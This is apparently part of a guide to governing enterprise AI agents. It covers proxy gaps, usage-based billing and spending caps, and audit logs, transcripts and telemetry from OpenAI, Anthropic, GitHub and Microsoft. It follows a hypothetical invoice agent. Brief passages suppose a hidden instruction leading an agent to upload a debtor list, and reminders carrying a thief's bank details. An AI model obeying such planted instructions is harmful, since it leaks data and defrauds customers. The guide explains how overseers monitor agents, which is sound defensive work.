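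Some traffic bypasses the company's proxy by accident. On Linux, commands in Cowork's sandbox don't use the proxy. On macOS and Windows, if the app can't download the script that specifies which proxy to use, traffic can go out directly without anyone noticing. A company that needs to guarantee that all traffic goes through the proxy has to block all other routes at its firewall, which may also break programs that never used the proxy.

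Inspecting encrypted traffic requires every computer to trust the company's security certificate. OpenAI's *Corporate network controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that blocking other ChatGPT workspaces requires this inspection and that the ChatGPT apps need extra certificates to work with it. Elsewhere, OpenAI advises companies to turn inspection off for its domains if possible, because inspection can cause errors in the Mac app. A customer that wants to block personal workspaces therefore has to keep inspection on and maintain the extra certificates.

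In cloud sessions, the company's proxy, like other office network monitoring, can't see what the vendor's servers send to other sites and services. Harmonic Security treats allowing cloud sessions as a choice between convenience and control. If the supplier kept the invoice task on the analyst's laptop, its proxy could see more, but the connector could still send the wrong email.

The company can also check traffic when an agent connects to one of the company's own systems. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* lists the network addresses OpenAI's products use to make requests, so the company can admit only requests from those addresses. The addresses don't identify the customer or user behind a request. If the supplier opened its ledger server to them without requiring a sign-in, another OpenAI customer's agent could also get in.

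## Spending limits and what they stop

An agent that uses only permitted tools and contacts only approved addresses can still run up a large bill. Vendors increasingly charge business customers for what their agents consume instead of a flat fee per person, and several large companies have spent far more than they planned. Customers can set limits in the vendor's console, but some of these only send a warning. The limits also cover only the cost of running an agent, not the money it spends on the company's behalf.

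### Why the bill is hard to predict

Usage pricing charges for the tokens (words or parts of words) that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI bills some Enterprise customers in credits and others in dollars. Customers on Anthropic's usage-based Enterprise plans can't turn off usage billing, and those that set their limit to "unlimited" still pay for all their usage. GitHub has also moved Copilot to usage-based billing, which shocked users who had never seen what heavy use costs, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026).

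An engineer at Uber, Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, breaks the company's AI spending down into six numbers that multiply:

total spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

A turn here is roughly one instruction and the agent's work on it, and a request is one call to the model. If each of the six numbers rose by 10%, spending would rise by 77%. A company can count its users and look up the price of a token, but the other numbers depend on how the agent does each task.

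Long tasks cost more than their length suggests, because the software resends the whole conversation to the model at each step. Suppose each step of the invoice task adds 2,000 tokens. The model reads 1.64 million tokens over 40 steps and 6.48 million over 80, nearly four times as many. Vendors reduce the cost by caching, or storing text the model has already processed and charging about a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. But Anthropic's cache lasts either five minutes or an hour. If the analyst goes to lunch before answering the agent's question, the company may pay full price for the whole history again.

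Large files and query results have a similar effect, since they stay in the conversation. In one of Uber's tests, an agent fetched 50 rows of a very wide database table in the usual way and used 1,431,594 tokens. When a script ran the same query and returned only a summary, the agent used 900.

A scheduled task can add costs that go unnoticed. The Monday invoice task, for example, costs money even if nobody reads the result. OpenAI warns that workspace agents may use more credits when they run on a schedule, work in active Slack channels, or produce documents, slides and spreadsheets.

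Cheaper tokens haven't lowered total spending. The consulting firm Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450% (Fortune, 2026), which implies that spending rose to about 2.75 times its earlier level. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*, based on the expense-software company's own data, reports that the biggest spenders' AI costs jump by 50% or more in about one month in four.

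### Companies that spent more than they planned

Uber's technology chief said in April 2026 that the company had already used up its AI budget for the year. Reports disagree about which budget. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) at one point calls it the IT budget, while *Uber's tech chief says the AI 'tokenmaxxing' era is ending* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls it the Claude Code budget, which would presumably be much smaller. Willison (2026) is not surprised by the overspending, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

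Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, as a spokesperson confirmed in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The limits were separate, so an employee who used both Cursor and Claude Code could spend $3,000 a month.

By August, Uber's weekly agent requests had grown to 9.4 times their February level, but its total AI spending had been roughly stable since April. With the model held constant, the cost per 1,000 requests was down almost 34% from its peak and the cost per session was down 52%. Mills's headline that Uber "cuts AI costs" is therefore true only of unit costs.

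Medisetty attributes the savings to engineering changes, such as using cheaper models for simple subtasks and shortening conversation histories, so the figures don't show how much the cap helped. Uber also seems to have loosened the cap. Medisetty describes one shared allowance across all the tools employees use interactively, with warnings at 50%, 80% and 100% of expected spending and a manager's approval required to spend more. The stated aim is "to avoid imposing strict caps".

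*Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reported on an internal announcement that the consulting firm would centrally fund only $29 of Claude usage per person each month from October 1. Employees who needed more had to find a project or team to pay for it, unless they had a premium plan with $250 of usage a week. Accenture told Forbes that it had not set a "firm limit" and that the $29 illustrated one part of its funding approach (Waterschoot, 2026, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*). The two accounts could both be right, because an allowance isn't a firm limit if a project can pay for the rest, but it works like one for an employee who has no project to charge.

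Some companies have withdrawn certain models altogether to save tokens, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees' AI Use Because It's Too Expensive*, which draws on sources and leaks from companies including Amazon, Adobe, Atlassian and Citi. The article also reports that AI spending at one company tripled to more than $15 million a month. Withdrawing an expensive model lowers the price of each token, but an agent on a cheaper model can still run for too long.

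The largest figure has the weakest support. In Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026), an unnamed consultant says that an unnamed client spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to set usage limits on employees' Claude licences. That would take about 333,000 employees spending $1,500 each, or about 67,000 spending $7,500, the monthly figure that *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) gives for the firms most committed to AI. A very large company could therefore have spent that much, but the consultant is the only source. Ramp repeats the story but cites Axios, so its account adds no new evidence.

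Some employers caused part of this spending by ranking employees on how much AI they used. Amazon shut down its ranking after people climbed it by giving AI pointless tasks. More companies have since set limits. Tesla told employees in July that they needed management approval to spend more than $200 a week, according to The News International's *Tesla puts $200 weekly limit on AI spending for employees* (2026). Apple lowered its cap in November, according to Tilo's *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (2026).

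### How OpenAI decides whether work can continue

OpenAI has separate limits for each employee and for the whole workspace. As OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* explains, both must allow a request before it can run. The checks amount to this procedure:

1. If the employee has an individual limit, called a user override, use that.
2. Otherwise, use the highest limit set for any of the employee's groups.
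3. If none of the groups has a limit, use the workspace default.
4. Block the request if the employee's usage this month has reached the limit.
5. Check the workspace separately. With credit billing, the request can run if the shared pool has credits left, or if the pool is empty but the workspace is still within its overage limit. With dollar billing, it can run if the workspace is within its monthly budget.
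6. When the work is finished, record what it cost.

For example, if the workspace default is 5,000 credits and an employee belongs to groups with limits of 7,000 and 8,000, the employee gets 8,000. An administrator can set a user override to give this person only 2,000. By contrast, an ordinary role in OpenAI's system can't take away what another role grants.

Raising an employee's limit doesn't raise the workspace cap, so an administrator can approve more credits and find that the employee still can't work. Another easy mistake is to enter only the extra amount. The limit applies to everything the employee has used since the period began, so if someone has used 800 credits and needs 500 more, the new limit has to be 1,300, and a limit of 500 would block them immediately.

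For a group, "No limit" means that members get the workspace default, but for workspace overages it means that no cap applies to usage after the shared pool runs out.

### Alerts and hard caps

A hard cap blocks further use, while an alert only notifies someone. OpenAI can alert administrators when the workspace reaches a chosen threshold, uses up its credits or reaches its overage limit. If a scheduled agent gets stuck in a loop on Saturday, the alert may sit unread until Monday.

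OpenAI sets no overage limit by default, so a customer that hasn't set one can use up its credits, keep working and be billed for the extra usage. Dollar billing also has no workspace cap until someone sets a monthly budget. A customer that switches from credits to dollars has to set this budget even if it already had an overage limit, because the old limit doesn't carry over.

Anthropic sends alerts at fixed points, according to the training company Enterprise DNA (2026): administrators get them at 75% and 90% of the organization's spending limit, and employees at 75% and 95% of their own. People who read the alerts have time to ask for a higher limit before they lose access.

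### An example: 100 employees and 400,000 credits

Suppose 100 of the linen supplier's employees use ChatGPT Enterprise with a limit of 6,000 credits each, and the company has bought a shared pool of 400,000 credits for the period. The individual limits add up to 600,000, so employees could use up the pool without any of them exceeding their own limit. Any further use would then depend on the overage limit.

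| Overage limit | What happens when the pool is empty | Most the 100 employees can use, before overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (the default) | Work continues and the company may pay for the extra usage | 600,000 credits |
| 50,000 | Work continues until the extra usage reaches 50,000 credits | 450,000 credits |
| 0 | New requests that need credits stop | 400,000 credits |

An overage limit of zero prevents most unplanned charges, but the credits go to whoever uses them first. If 66 employees each use their full 6,000 credits, they consume 396,000 and leave 4,000 for the other 34. An employee who has barely used ChatGPT all month could lose access because of colleagues who stayed within their limits.

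Limits of 4,000 would prevent this, since 100 times 4,000 is the size of the pool. But heavy users would have to stop while light users' credits went unused. Limits of 6,000 make sense if the company expects many employees to use much less, and it can check that expectation after the first month.

Even with a limit of zero, the balance can fall below zero, because OpenAI can't always tell what a task will cost until it finishes. Suppose ten agents each start a task when the pool has 1,000 credits left, and each task ends up costing 300. All ten can start because the balance is still positive. Together they use 3,000 credits, which takes the balance to minus 2,000 before OpenAI blocks new requests.

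Employees can exceed their individual limits in the same way. An employee who has used 5,950 of 6,000 credits can start a task that uses 400 and end the month at 6,350. OpenAI describes these overruns as slight, but the total overrun depends on how many tasks are running when the credits run out. Many companies schedule tasks for the same hour on Monday morning, which could make it larger.

### Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft

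Anthropic similarly lets an administrator set limits for the organization, a group and an individual member. According to Anthropic, a member's own limit replaces any monthly limit from their seat type or group. The organization's limit still applies, and so do pooled group budgets, which a whole team shares. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced group limits alongside Cowork's general release. With a pooled budget, the supplier could stop the sales team from using up money meant for finance.

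| | OpenAI (ChatGPT Enterprise) | Anthropic (Claude Enterprise) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual limit | Replaces group limits and the workspace default | Replaces seat and group limits for each member |
| Shared cap | Whole workspace | Whole organization, plus pooled budgets for groups |
| Overshoot | A task already running may finish | The request that crosses the limit goes through |
| Alerts | At thresholds the administrator chooses | Administrators at 75% and 90%, members at 75% and 95% |
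| Requests for more | Built in and on by default | Built in |

The difference in overshoot could matter for agents. Anthropic's system checks the limit before each request and calculates the cost afterwards, according to help text reproduced in Classmethod's *I tried setting up a spending limit in Claude Enterprise*. If it checks each of the many requests an agent makes during a task, the overrun will be smaller than if it checked only once per task, but the agent may stop halfway. The invoice agent might send 15 reminders and then run out of budget before it records them in the ledger.

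Employees can use Claude in shared Slack channels through Claude Tag, a product still in beta. Anthropic charges this work to the organization rather than the employee's seat, so individual and group spending limits don't cap it. To cap it, an administrator has to set a separate limit for Claude Tag and can add one for each channel. On the Team plan, Anthropic requires customers to buy credits and set the Claude Tag limit before Claude will respond in channels. It only recommends setting the limit for Enterprise customers that pay by invoice, although they may have much more to lose.

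GitHub's 59-minute limit on cloud agent sessions also restricts costs, because a stuck session can't run all night, but it doesn't limit how many sessions a developer starts. Some customers have restricted access. AT&T, for example, has started limiting some employees' use of GitHub Copilot, Constantin reports.

Microsoft charges for Agent 365 by the number of people, so the fee is predictable, but the product manages agents, and the cost of running them may be billed separately. A customer should ask both vendors whether a budget blocks use or only sends an alert, whether it includes scheduled work, and what happens to running tasks when the budget runs out. Axios, citing The Verge, reports that Microsoft itself cancelled most of its Claude Code licences, partly because of the expense.

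### A budget for a single agent

A company may want to limit an invoice agent to $50 a month, no matter who runs it. In April 2026, OpenAI offered no spending caps or alerts for individual agents. Its help page from October describes limits for users, groups and workspaces but none for individual agents, so per-agent limits may still be unavailable.

Administrators can at least see which agents people use most. OpenAI promised in April to show how many credits each agent consumes. The credit reports it announced in *New usage analytics and updated spend controls for enterprises* (2026) break spending down by user, product and model, so they are less useful when one user runs several agents.

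If an agent doesn't have its own budget, a bad design can make it use up credits that people need for other work. If the invoice agent keeps retrying a failed step and its usage counts towards the analyst's limit, the analyst may lose access to ChatGPT for the rest of the month. If many colleagues run the agent, it may become a large expense for the company even though each person stays within their own limit.

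The supplier could try running the scheduled task from a separate user account with a low individual limit. This would need another licence, and the supplier would have to test whether OpenAI charges the work to that account. Running the task less often or giving it smaller files would also save money, but neither would cap spending.

Anthropic's channel limits work almost like a budget for one agent if Claude does only one job in a channel. But if colleagues also ask Claude for help with presentations there, both kinds of work count toward the same limit.

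Uber has built its own controls, with separate spending tiers for the agents it manages centrally. It also tracks each agent's cost per result, such as a completed code review. Cost per result is more informative than a monthly total because an agent that costs twice as much may be doing three times the work. Few 300-person companies have the engineers to build something similar.

### Money that an agent spends

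Limits on tokens or credits don't limit what an agent can buy. Suppose a linen supplier gives an agent access to its purchasing system and asks it to reorder tablecloths. The agent misreads 400 as 4,000 and places an order for $30,000. Running the agent might cost only a dollar or two, so even a strict usage cap wouldn't stop the order.

The company needs a separate limit on what the agent buys. It can keep the agent from placing orders at all, or require a person's approval for each one. OpenAI's rules on the details of an action could block orders above $500, if the purchasing connector provides the amount in a form the rule can check. But a rule that checks each order separately would allow 60 orders of $499. To limit the total, the company needs a cap in the purchasing system or on the payment card, where every order counts towards the same sum.

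An agent can also lose money without a purchase appearing on a card, for example by writing off an unpaid invoice or offering a hotel a refund. The 15 reminders with a thief's bank details could cost customers thousands of dollars, although the agent needed very few tokens to send them. Spending caps stop waste and eventually a runaway loop, but they are a poor defence against harmful actions because those actions can use very little of the budget.

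The ChatGPT budget also doesn't cover some running costs. OpenAI bills separately for its API, which a company's own programs use to call OpenAI's models. If an agent writes a program that calls a model through the API thousands of times, the ChatGPT budget won't stop those calls. It won't limit the bill for a cloud server that an agent starts and nobody turns off, either.

### When a cap blocks useful work

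The main objection to caps is that they treat valuable and trivial work alike. Accenture's announcement upset an employee who usually spent $500 to $1,000 a month building and testing an AI product for several clients. According to leaked Accenture audio in 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here*, a big source of token use is people converting PDFs into presentation slides. A $29 limit would affect both, but the client project might well earn back its costs. In Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend*, a customer's chief information officer similarly refuses to slow down the people behind the company's best quarter.

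Vendors answer this objection by letting employees request more and by allowing exceptions. In ChatGPT, an employee who is close to the limit can ask for more and explain why. An administrator, or a group manager with the right permission, can change the amount and approve it permanently or until the end of the period. Anthropic also lets companies handle such requests through their own software. It advises them to base group limits on what a typical member needs and to set individual limits for exceptions, such as an analyst with a heavy monthly job. If the list of exceptions keeps growing, Anthropic suggests giving those people their own group.

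Letting employees request approval to exceed a spending cap works well if somebody replies quickly. Uber emphasizes simple approvals that take effect fast, and its early warnings give engineers time to plan. If approval takes three days, people may turn to personal accounts, where the company has no control over costs or data. Managers can also start approving every request by habit, much as employees do with permission prompts, and the cap then becomes little more than an alert.

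The timing of resets makes the problem worse for some teams. By default, OpenAI resets individual limits on the first of the month, so employees are most likely to run out in the last few days, when accountants are closing the books. The supplier could temporarily raise the finance team's limits each month or, if its billing cycle starts on a more convenient date, reset the limits then.

Someone also has to be there to make a request. If the invoice task reaches its limit at six on Monday morning, the analyst may discover at nine that no reminders are ready. A company can avoid some of these interruptions by reducing waste before it lowers anyone's limit. Anthropic lets administrators choose a default model for each group, so routine work can start on a cheaper one. Uber uses cheaper models for simple subtasks and shows engineers the running cost of each session, so they can stop an expensive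 mistake before it reaches any cap.

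## Records: audit logs, transcripts and telemetry

An agent can stay within its permissions, its allowlist and its budget and still send one hotel's balance to another. The linen supplier then has to find out what went wrong and which other customers it affects, and it can do this only from records it was already keeping. Agent products produce three kinds of record:

- An audit log lists events such as sign-ins, file uploads and setting changes, with the time and the account responsible.
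- A session transcript stores one agent task, including the prompts, replies and tool calls.
- Telemetry is a live stream of event records that the product sends to the customer's own monitoring system.

### What Anthropic's records contain

Anthropic offers audit logs, transcripts and telemetry separately. Its audit log, the Activity Feed, shows who did what and when, but contains no prompts or replies. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, new events appear within a minute and stay available for six years. Customers fetch them through the Compliance API, an interface for security and legal teams' software. The feed starts when the customer turns on the API, and Anthropic can't add earlier events. Administrators can also download an audit log as a spreadsheet file, but it goes back only 180 days (Katagiri, 2026, *Here's a summary of what you can do with Claude Enterprise's Compliance*).

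The Compliance API also returns transcripts of Cowork sessions, which it left out at first. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that they contain the employee's prompts, Claude's replies, and the tool calls with their results. They omit the model's private reasoning, the definitions of its tools, and all images and PDFs. By default, Anthropic cuts each tool input and each text result at 10,000 bytes. If a tool returned 140 invoices of 200 bytes each, the transcript would show only the first 50. The customer's software can request a limit of up to about a megabyte instead, and an investigator should do so.

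Anthropic builds the transcript of a local session from the requests that reach its servers, so anything on the laptop that Claude never received is missing. If a script opens 300 files and returns one total, the transcript contains the script and the total but not the files.

Some sessions have no transcript at all:

- Claude Code sessions in the cloud, and those that use an API key or run through another company's cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock
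- local sessions under a "zero data retention" arrangement, in which Anthropic doesn't keep the content
- local sessions in products other than Cowork and Claude Code, if the organization has enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law

Customers retrieve records of tasks in Anthropic's combined chat and agent product through the part of the interface that handles chats. A company that exports only Cowork sessions could turn on the combined product and stop collecting records of new tasks without noticing.

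Anthropic's telemetry uses OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, lists five types of event: prompts, decisions about whether a tool may run, tool results, requests to the model, and errors. Newer versions add the model's responses. The events also include approximate costs, which the transcripts lack.

In current versions, telemetry contains only metadata by default, such as the time of a tool call and whether it succeeded. A company can add the text of prompts, replies and tool inputs through a policy on its employees' computers. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* says the policy has no effect on scheduled tasks in the cloud or on sessions that start on the web or a phone. For Cowork, telemetry never includes the content of tool results, so it can't show what the agent read in the ledger.

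Transcripts require the Enterprise plan, and Anthropic stores them. Telemetry is also available on the Team plan, but the customer has to run a collector (a program that receives the events) and pay to store the events.

### OpenAI, GitHub and Microsoft

OpenAI puts administrative events and agents' activity in the same logs. They record when someone creates or changes an agent, when a run starts, finishes or fails, the agent's messages and connector calls, and when it reads or changes its memory. A related interface provides a record of every change to each agent and a trace of every run. If a builder changed the invoice agent to "Never ask" on Friday, an administrator should be able to find that change on Monday.

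The logs arrive as JSONL files, a text format with one event per line, and nobody can alter a file afterwards. Each file covers roughly 10 minutes. OpenAI aims to include 99% of events within 30 minutes, so a company with 10,000 events a day could still expect about 100 to arrive later. OpenAI may also deliver the same event twice, so each event has an ID that lets the customer's software discard duplicates.

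GitHub's audit log records whether an agent took an action and who initiated it. Suppose a developer with the username octocat asks Copilot to fix a bug, and Copilot opens a pull request, a proposal to change the code. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, the entry lists the action as `pull_request.create`, sets `actor_is_agent` to true and gives octocat as the `user`. The `agent_session_id` field identifies the session. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* describes another event that shows when a session starts, finishes or fails.

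That log doesn't include the prompts developers send from their own computers, as the security company Cantina notes in *Who was the agent acting on behalf of*. In July, GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced a separate feed of prompts, responses and tool calls. It covers the cloud agent, the command-line tool and several code editors, but only for companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts.

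Microsoft's audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot records the user, the time, the files and emails Copilot accessed, and the agents involved. Microsoft includes logging for its own products in its standard audit service but charges per record for some interactions with other companies' AI applications.

| | Anthropic (Claude Cowork) | OpenAI (workspace agents) | GitHub (Copilot) | Microsoft (Microsoft 365 Copilot) |
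|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Sign-ins, files and settings, without prompts | Changes to agents, along with their runs | Agents' actions, with the person behind them | User, time, content accessed, agents involved |
| Prompts and tool calls | Transcripts; optional in telemetry | Agent messages and connector calls; traces of runs | Stream or API, in preview | Transcripts for agents built in Copilot Studio |
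| Delay | Audit log: 1 minute; transcripts: usually minutes; telemetry: live | 99% of events within 30 minutes | Streamed; measure the delay in a test | Measure in a test |
| How long the vendor keeps it | Audit log: 6 years; local transcripts: 6 years by default | Logs: 30 days | Audit log: 180 days; session data by API: 48 hours | 180 days by default |
| Who can get it | Enterprise; telemetry also on Team | Enterprise and Edu | Session data only with company-managed accounts | Included for Microsoft's own products |

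### Matching the records

No single record is complete, so an investigator has to work out which entries across records belong to the same task. Anthropic's telemetry and compliance records share user and organization identifiers. An investigator can take the user ID from a transcript, find the same person's telemetry, and narrow it down by time. Within the telemetry, a prompt ID links every event that followed from one instruction. Anthropic recommends sorting events by time before sequence number, because the numbering restarts when a paused session resumes.

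The session ID in GitHub's audit log links an event to the agent session that produced it. The fields GitHub lists for its streamed prompts and responses don't include that ID, so organizations may again have to match a pull request to the exact prompt by user and time.

Investigators can easily miss scheduled tasks. When the invoice task runs on Anthropic's servers on a Monday morning, the session's owner is an agent, and a separate field names the employee who started it. A filter on the analyst's user ID checks only the owner of each cloud session, so the results leave out every scheduled run. The record also lacks the task's name and schedule, so an analyst with six scheduled tasks may have to recognize the right one from its prompt.

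In the company's other systems, an agent that uses the analyst's account may be indistinguishable from the analyst. An agent with its own identity in Entra is easier to trace because Microsoft records its sign-ins separately.

### An email to the wrong hotel

Suppose the analyst starts the invoice task in a local Cowork session at 9:05 on Monday. At 9:14 the agent emails the Harbour Hotel a reminder that contains the Harbour Lodge's balance. The Harbour Hotel phones on Wednesday to complain. The supplier is on the Enterprise plan and has turned on both the Compliance API and telemetry with tool details.

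| Question | Where to look | What may remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked, and for what? | Transcript: the user and the prompt | Whether someone else was using the analyst's account; the audit log's network addresses can help |
| What did the agent read? | Transcript: tool calls and their results | The contents of scanned letters, and anything past the size limit |
| Who approved the email? | Telemetry: the employee, or the software automatically | How carefully the employee read it |
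| What did the agent send, and to whom? | Transcript for the tool call; the email service for the message itself | Whether the recipient opened it |
| Had someone loosened the settings? | Audit log: administrative changes | Why they did it |

The investigator starts with the message in the analyst's sent folder, which gives the time and the recipient, and then finds the session. The transcript shows that the agent searched the ledger for "Harbour", found both hotels, and combined one's address with the other's balance. It doesn't show why the agent combined them, because Anthropic leaves out the model's reasoning. The telemetry shows that the automatic check allowed the email and that nobody reviewed it.

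This is enough to fix the problem. The supplier can tell the agent to match customers by account number instead of name, and have the analyst review the whole batch before it goes out. It can also search earlier transcripts for the same mistake, since the Harbour Lodge may have received the other hotel's balance in October.

If the supplier had only one of these records, it could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The email service would show a message from the analyst's account, and a manager might blame the analyst for a typing error. The audit log would show a normal sign-in and no change to the settings. The transcript would show how the agent mixed up the hotels but might not show whether a person had approved the email. The supplier needs to know this to choose the right remedy, because a hurried reviewer needs a better way to review, whereas a setting that skips review needs changing.

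On the Team plan, which doesn't include transcripts, the supplier would most likely have only telemetry. With the default settings, it could tell that a tool ran at 9:14 and whether the analyst approved it, but not who received the email or what it said. The events might not include the connector's name, because Anthropic treats the names of connectors' tools as part of the optional content.

### Why a log comes too late

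A log entry describes something that has already happened. If the agent sends 40 reminders at 20-second intervals, the last one goes out 13 minutes after the first. Under OpenAI's target, the log file could arrive after all 40 have been sent.

Telemetry is faster, and the supplier could set up an alert for an unusual burst of emails. But if the alert goes off at the first wrong email and the analyst takes five minutes to react, the agent sends about 15 more. Software could respond sooner by revoking the agent's access to the email service, but the agent would already have sent at least one email.

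An organization may keep records that no one reads. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, warns that "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control". It advises companies to send the records to wherever they already collect security logs and to name the person who will read them. A 300-person supplier may not collect security logs anywhere, but it could at least have someone compare a sample of Monday's emails with the ledger each week.

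Preventing the email requires a check before the tool runs. Anthropic's inference hooks can do this, as can a product that the security company CrowdStrike sells for agents built in Copilot Studio. CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* explains that the product compares the tool's name and inputs with the company's policy and returns "allow" or "block". These checks can only apply rules that someone has already written. A company often learns from its logs which rules it needs, and after an incident the logs show which hotels to phone.

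### Keeping and deleting records

The supplier's customers may take weeks to notice a mistake, since some hotels have 60 days to pay. OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for only 30 days and tells companies that need them longer to download them continuously. GitHub's interface returns only the last 48 hours of session data. If something goes wrong on Friday afternoon, a security team that starts looking on Monday morning won't be able to retrieve the data unless the company was already streaming it to its own systems.

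Anthropic keeps local transcripts for six years unless the organization sets its own period, which can't be shorter than 30 days. In organizations with the HIPAA settings, the transcripts last at most 30 days. If a clinic learns after six weeks that an agent sent a patient's details to the wrong address, it will have no transcript unless it saved a copy.

Cloud sessions are kept indefinitely by default, but an employee can delete one, after which the Compliance API no longer returns its transcript. An analyst embarrassed by a mistake could therefore delete the best evidence of it. A company that relies on these transcripts should export them regularly, perhaps every night.

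Anthropic doesn't yet offer a way to delete transcripts of local sessions through the Compliance API, and administrators can't centrally control the copy of the conversation on the employee's computer. If an employee pastes a password or a medical letter into a task, the employer can't remove just that transcript from Anthropic's records.

Shortening the retention period only partly solves this. The Compliance API immediately stops returning anything older than the new limit, but Anthropic still stores each message for the period that applied when the message was captured. The setting also covers the whole organization, so a limit that suits the legal team may be too short for finance. Lengthening the period later doesn't bring back expired messages.

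### Security software inside the agent's workspace

Endpoint security software can fill some gaps in a local session's transcript, but it has trouble telling the agent's actions from the employee's. Techzine's *CrowdStrike Falcon update makes the endpoint the hub for AI security* reports CrowdStrike's view that agents' behaviour is almost indistinguishable from that of legitimate users. CrowdStrike sells a product for this problem, but the difficulty is real, since a local agent opens files under the employee's own login.

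The sensor that customers can run inside Cowork's virtual machine reports to the same console as their other sensors. If a hidden instruction made Claude write a script that uploads the list of debtors, the transcript might contain only the script, but the sensor could record the connection the script made. The program that drives the agent reads and writes files outside the virtual machine, so customers still need a sensor there too.

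Neither sensor would have flagged the email to the Harbour Hotel, because emailing an existing customer through an approved connector is normal activity. Only someone who compares the email with the ledger can tell that the balance is wrong.

### Employees' privacy

Full transcripts are the most useful record for investigators, but also the most intrusive for employees. Anthropic doesn't mask passwords, web addresses or personal data in them. If an employee asks Claude for help with a sick leave request or a complaint about a manager, anyone with access to the transcripts can read it. Such requests are more likely in a product that combines chat with agent tasks, because people ask chatbots about all kinds of things.

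Telemetry can reveal sensitive information even when it excludes content. Anthropic always includes the employee's email address and the paths of the folders connected to a task, so a folder named "Grievance against my manager" would appear in the monitoring system even if nobody had recorded any prompts.

Privacy law can restrict this kind of monitoring. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, an employer needs a lawful basis for processing records about identifiable employees and should collect no more than its purpose requires. Rules differ between countries, and some countries require employers to notify employees or consult their representatives, so an employer should get local legal advice before turning on full recording.

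Employees also benefit from good records. Without the transcript, the analyst might have taken the blame for the agent's mistake. The conflict is mostly about who can read the content, how often and for how long, and an employer can reduce it in several ways.

One option is to separate routine review from investigation. Nobody can change the permissions on a key for Anthropic's Compliance API after creating it. The supplier could give its everyday reviewer a key that can read only the audit log, and keep a second key that can also read transcripts for incidents. The second key needs careful protection because Anthropic offers no permission that limits it to one team, so whoever has it can read the sessions of everyone in the organization.

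The employer can also monitor the people who read employees' transcripts. When Katagiri fetched a list of users through the Compliance API, the Activity Feed recorded the time of the request, its network address and the key used. Someone other than the investigator could check these entries and ask why the investigator read each transcript. Katagiri also notes that Anthropic recommends separate keys for reading and deleting, so a person who steals a reading key can't use it to destroy evidence.

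Another way is to collect less. A company can leave content out of its telemetry and have its collector remove folder names and replace email addresses with codes. Microsoft lets customers use retention policies for agents built in Copilot Studio so that it doesn't keep the text of users' messages and the agent's responses. Each of these steps also removes evidence. Without the tool details, for instance, the supplier's telemetry wouldn't show which hotel received the email.

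For the invoice task, the supplier could collect telemetry without content from everyone, set an alert for bursts of outgoing email, and open a transcript only after an alert or a complaint. It should tell employees what it records, who can read it and when. This limits reading more than collection, because once the Compliance API is on, Anthropic captures local sessions for all employees who use their work accounts. To keep some conversations out of the record, an employer has to tell employees not to have them in the company's Claude account.

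## How far controls trail new features

Many of the controls that companies now have over agents are newer than the agents themselves. When Claude Cowork first reached companies in January 2026, an administrator couldn't retrieve a session transcript or give the product to the finance team alone. Both are now possible on the Enterprise plan. The delay is the control lag:

control lag = date a control reached a group of customers − date the feature reached the same group

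The lag is zero if a feature and its controls arrive together. It also depends on which customers you consider, because vendors release features in stages. Cowork reached Anthropic's Max subscribers on January 12, Pro subscribers on January 16, and Team and Enterprise customers on January 23. Max and Pro are plans for individuals and have no administrator, so a company's wait for controls starts on January 23.

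The dates below are when customers could first use each feature or control, including in preview. Dating features from their first preview but controls from their general release would exaggerate the lag.

### Cowork from January to August

Anthropic launched Cowork as a "research preview" for subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month (Nolan, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, 2026). The company said it was releasing the product early to learn what people would use it for (Anthropic, *Cowork*, 2026). Eleven days after the launch, it extended the preview to Team and Enterprise customers and turned Cowork on for them by default.

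An archived copy of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026) shows which controls those customers had in late March, after two months. One switch turned Cowork on or off for the whole organization, and a company that wanted it for only some employees had to contact Anthropic. Cowork's activity was missing from the audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports. Conversation histories stayed on employees' computers, where administrators couldn't manage or export them. Customers could stream some telemetry, but Anthropic warned that it didn't replace audit logs and told companies that needed an audit trail not to "enable Cowork for regulated workloads."

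New features kept arriving during this period. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list a plugin marketplace with its own administrator controls on February 24 and scheduled tasks a day later. On April 9, the day of the general release, Anthropic added group roles, group spending limits, usage analytics, wider telemetry and organization-wide settings for each connector tool. From May 28, companies could set connector permissions by role.

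Transcripts of Claude Cowork and Claude Code sessions took the longest to become available. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026), a company blog post, gives August 11 as the date they were added to the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* acknowledges that the addition "closes a gap". According to Harmonic Security, the addition left beta on August 26, but the separate audit log export still contained no Cowork events in mid-September.

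Suppose the linen supplier scheduled its invoice task for the first Monday after scheduled tasks became available. By August 11 the task would have run 24 times. At 40 reminders per run, the agent would have sent 960 emails before the supplier could retrieve a transcript centrally.

### The lags compared

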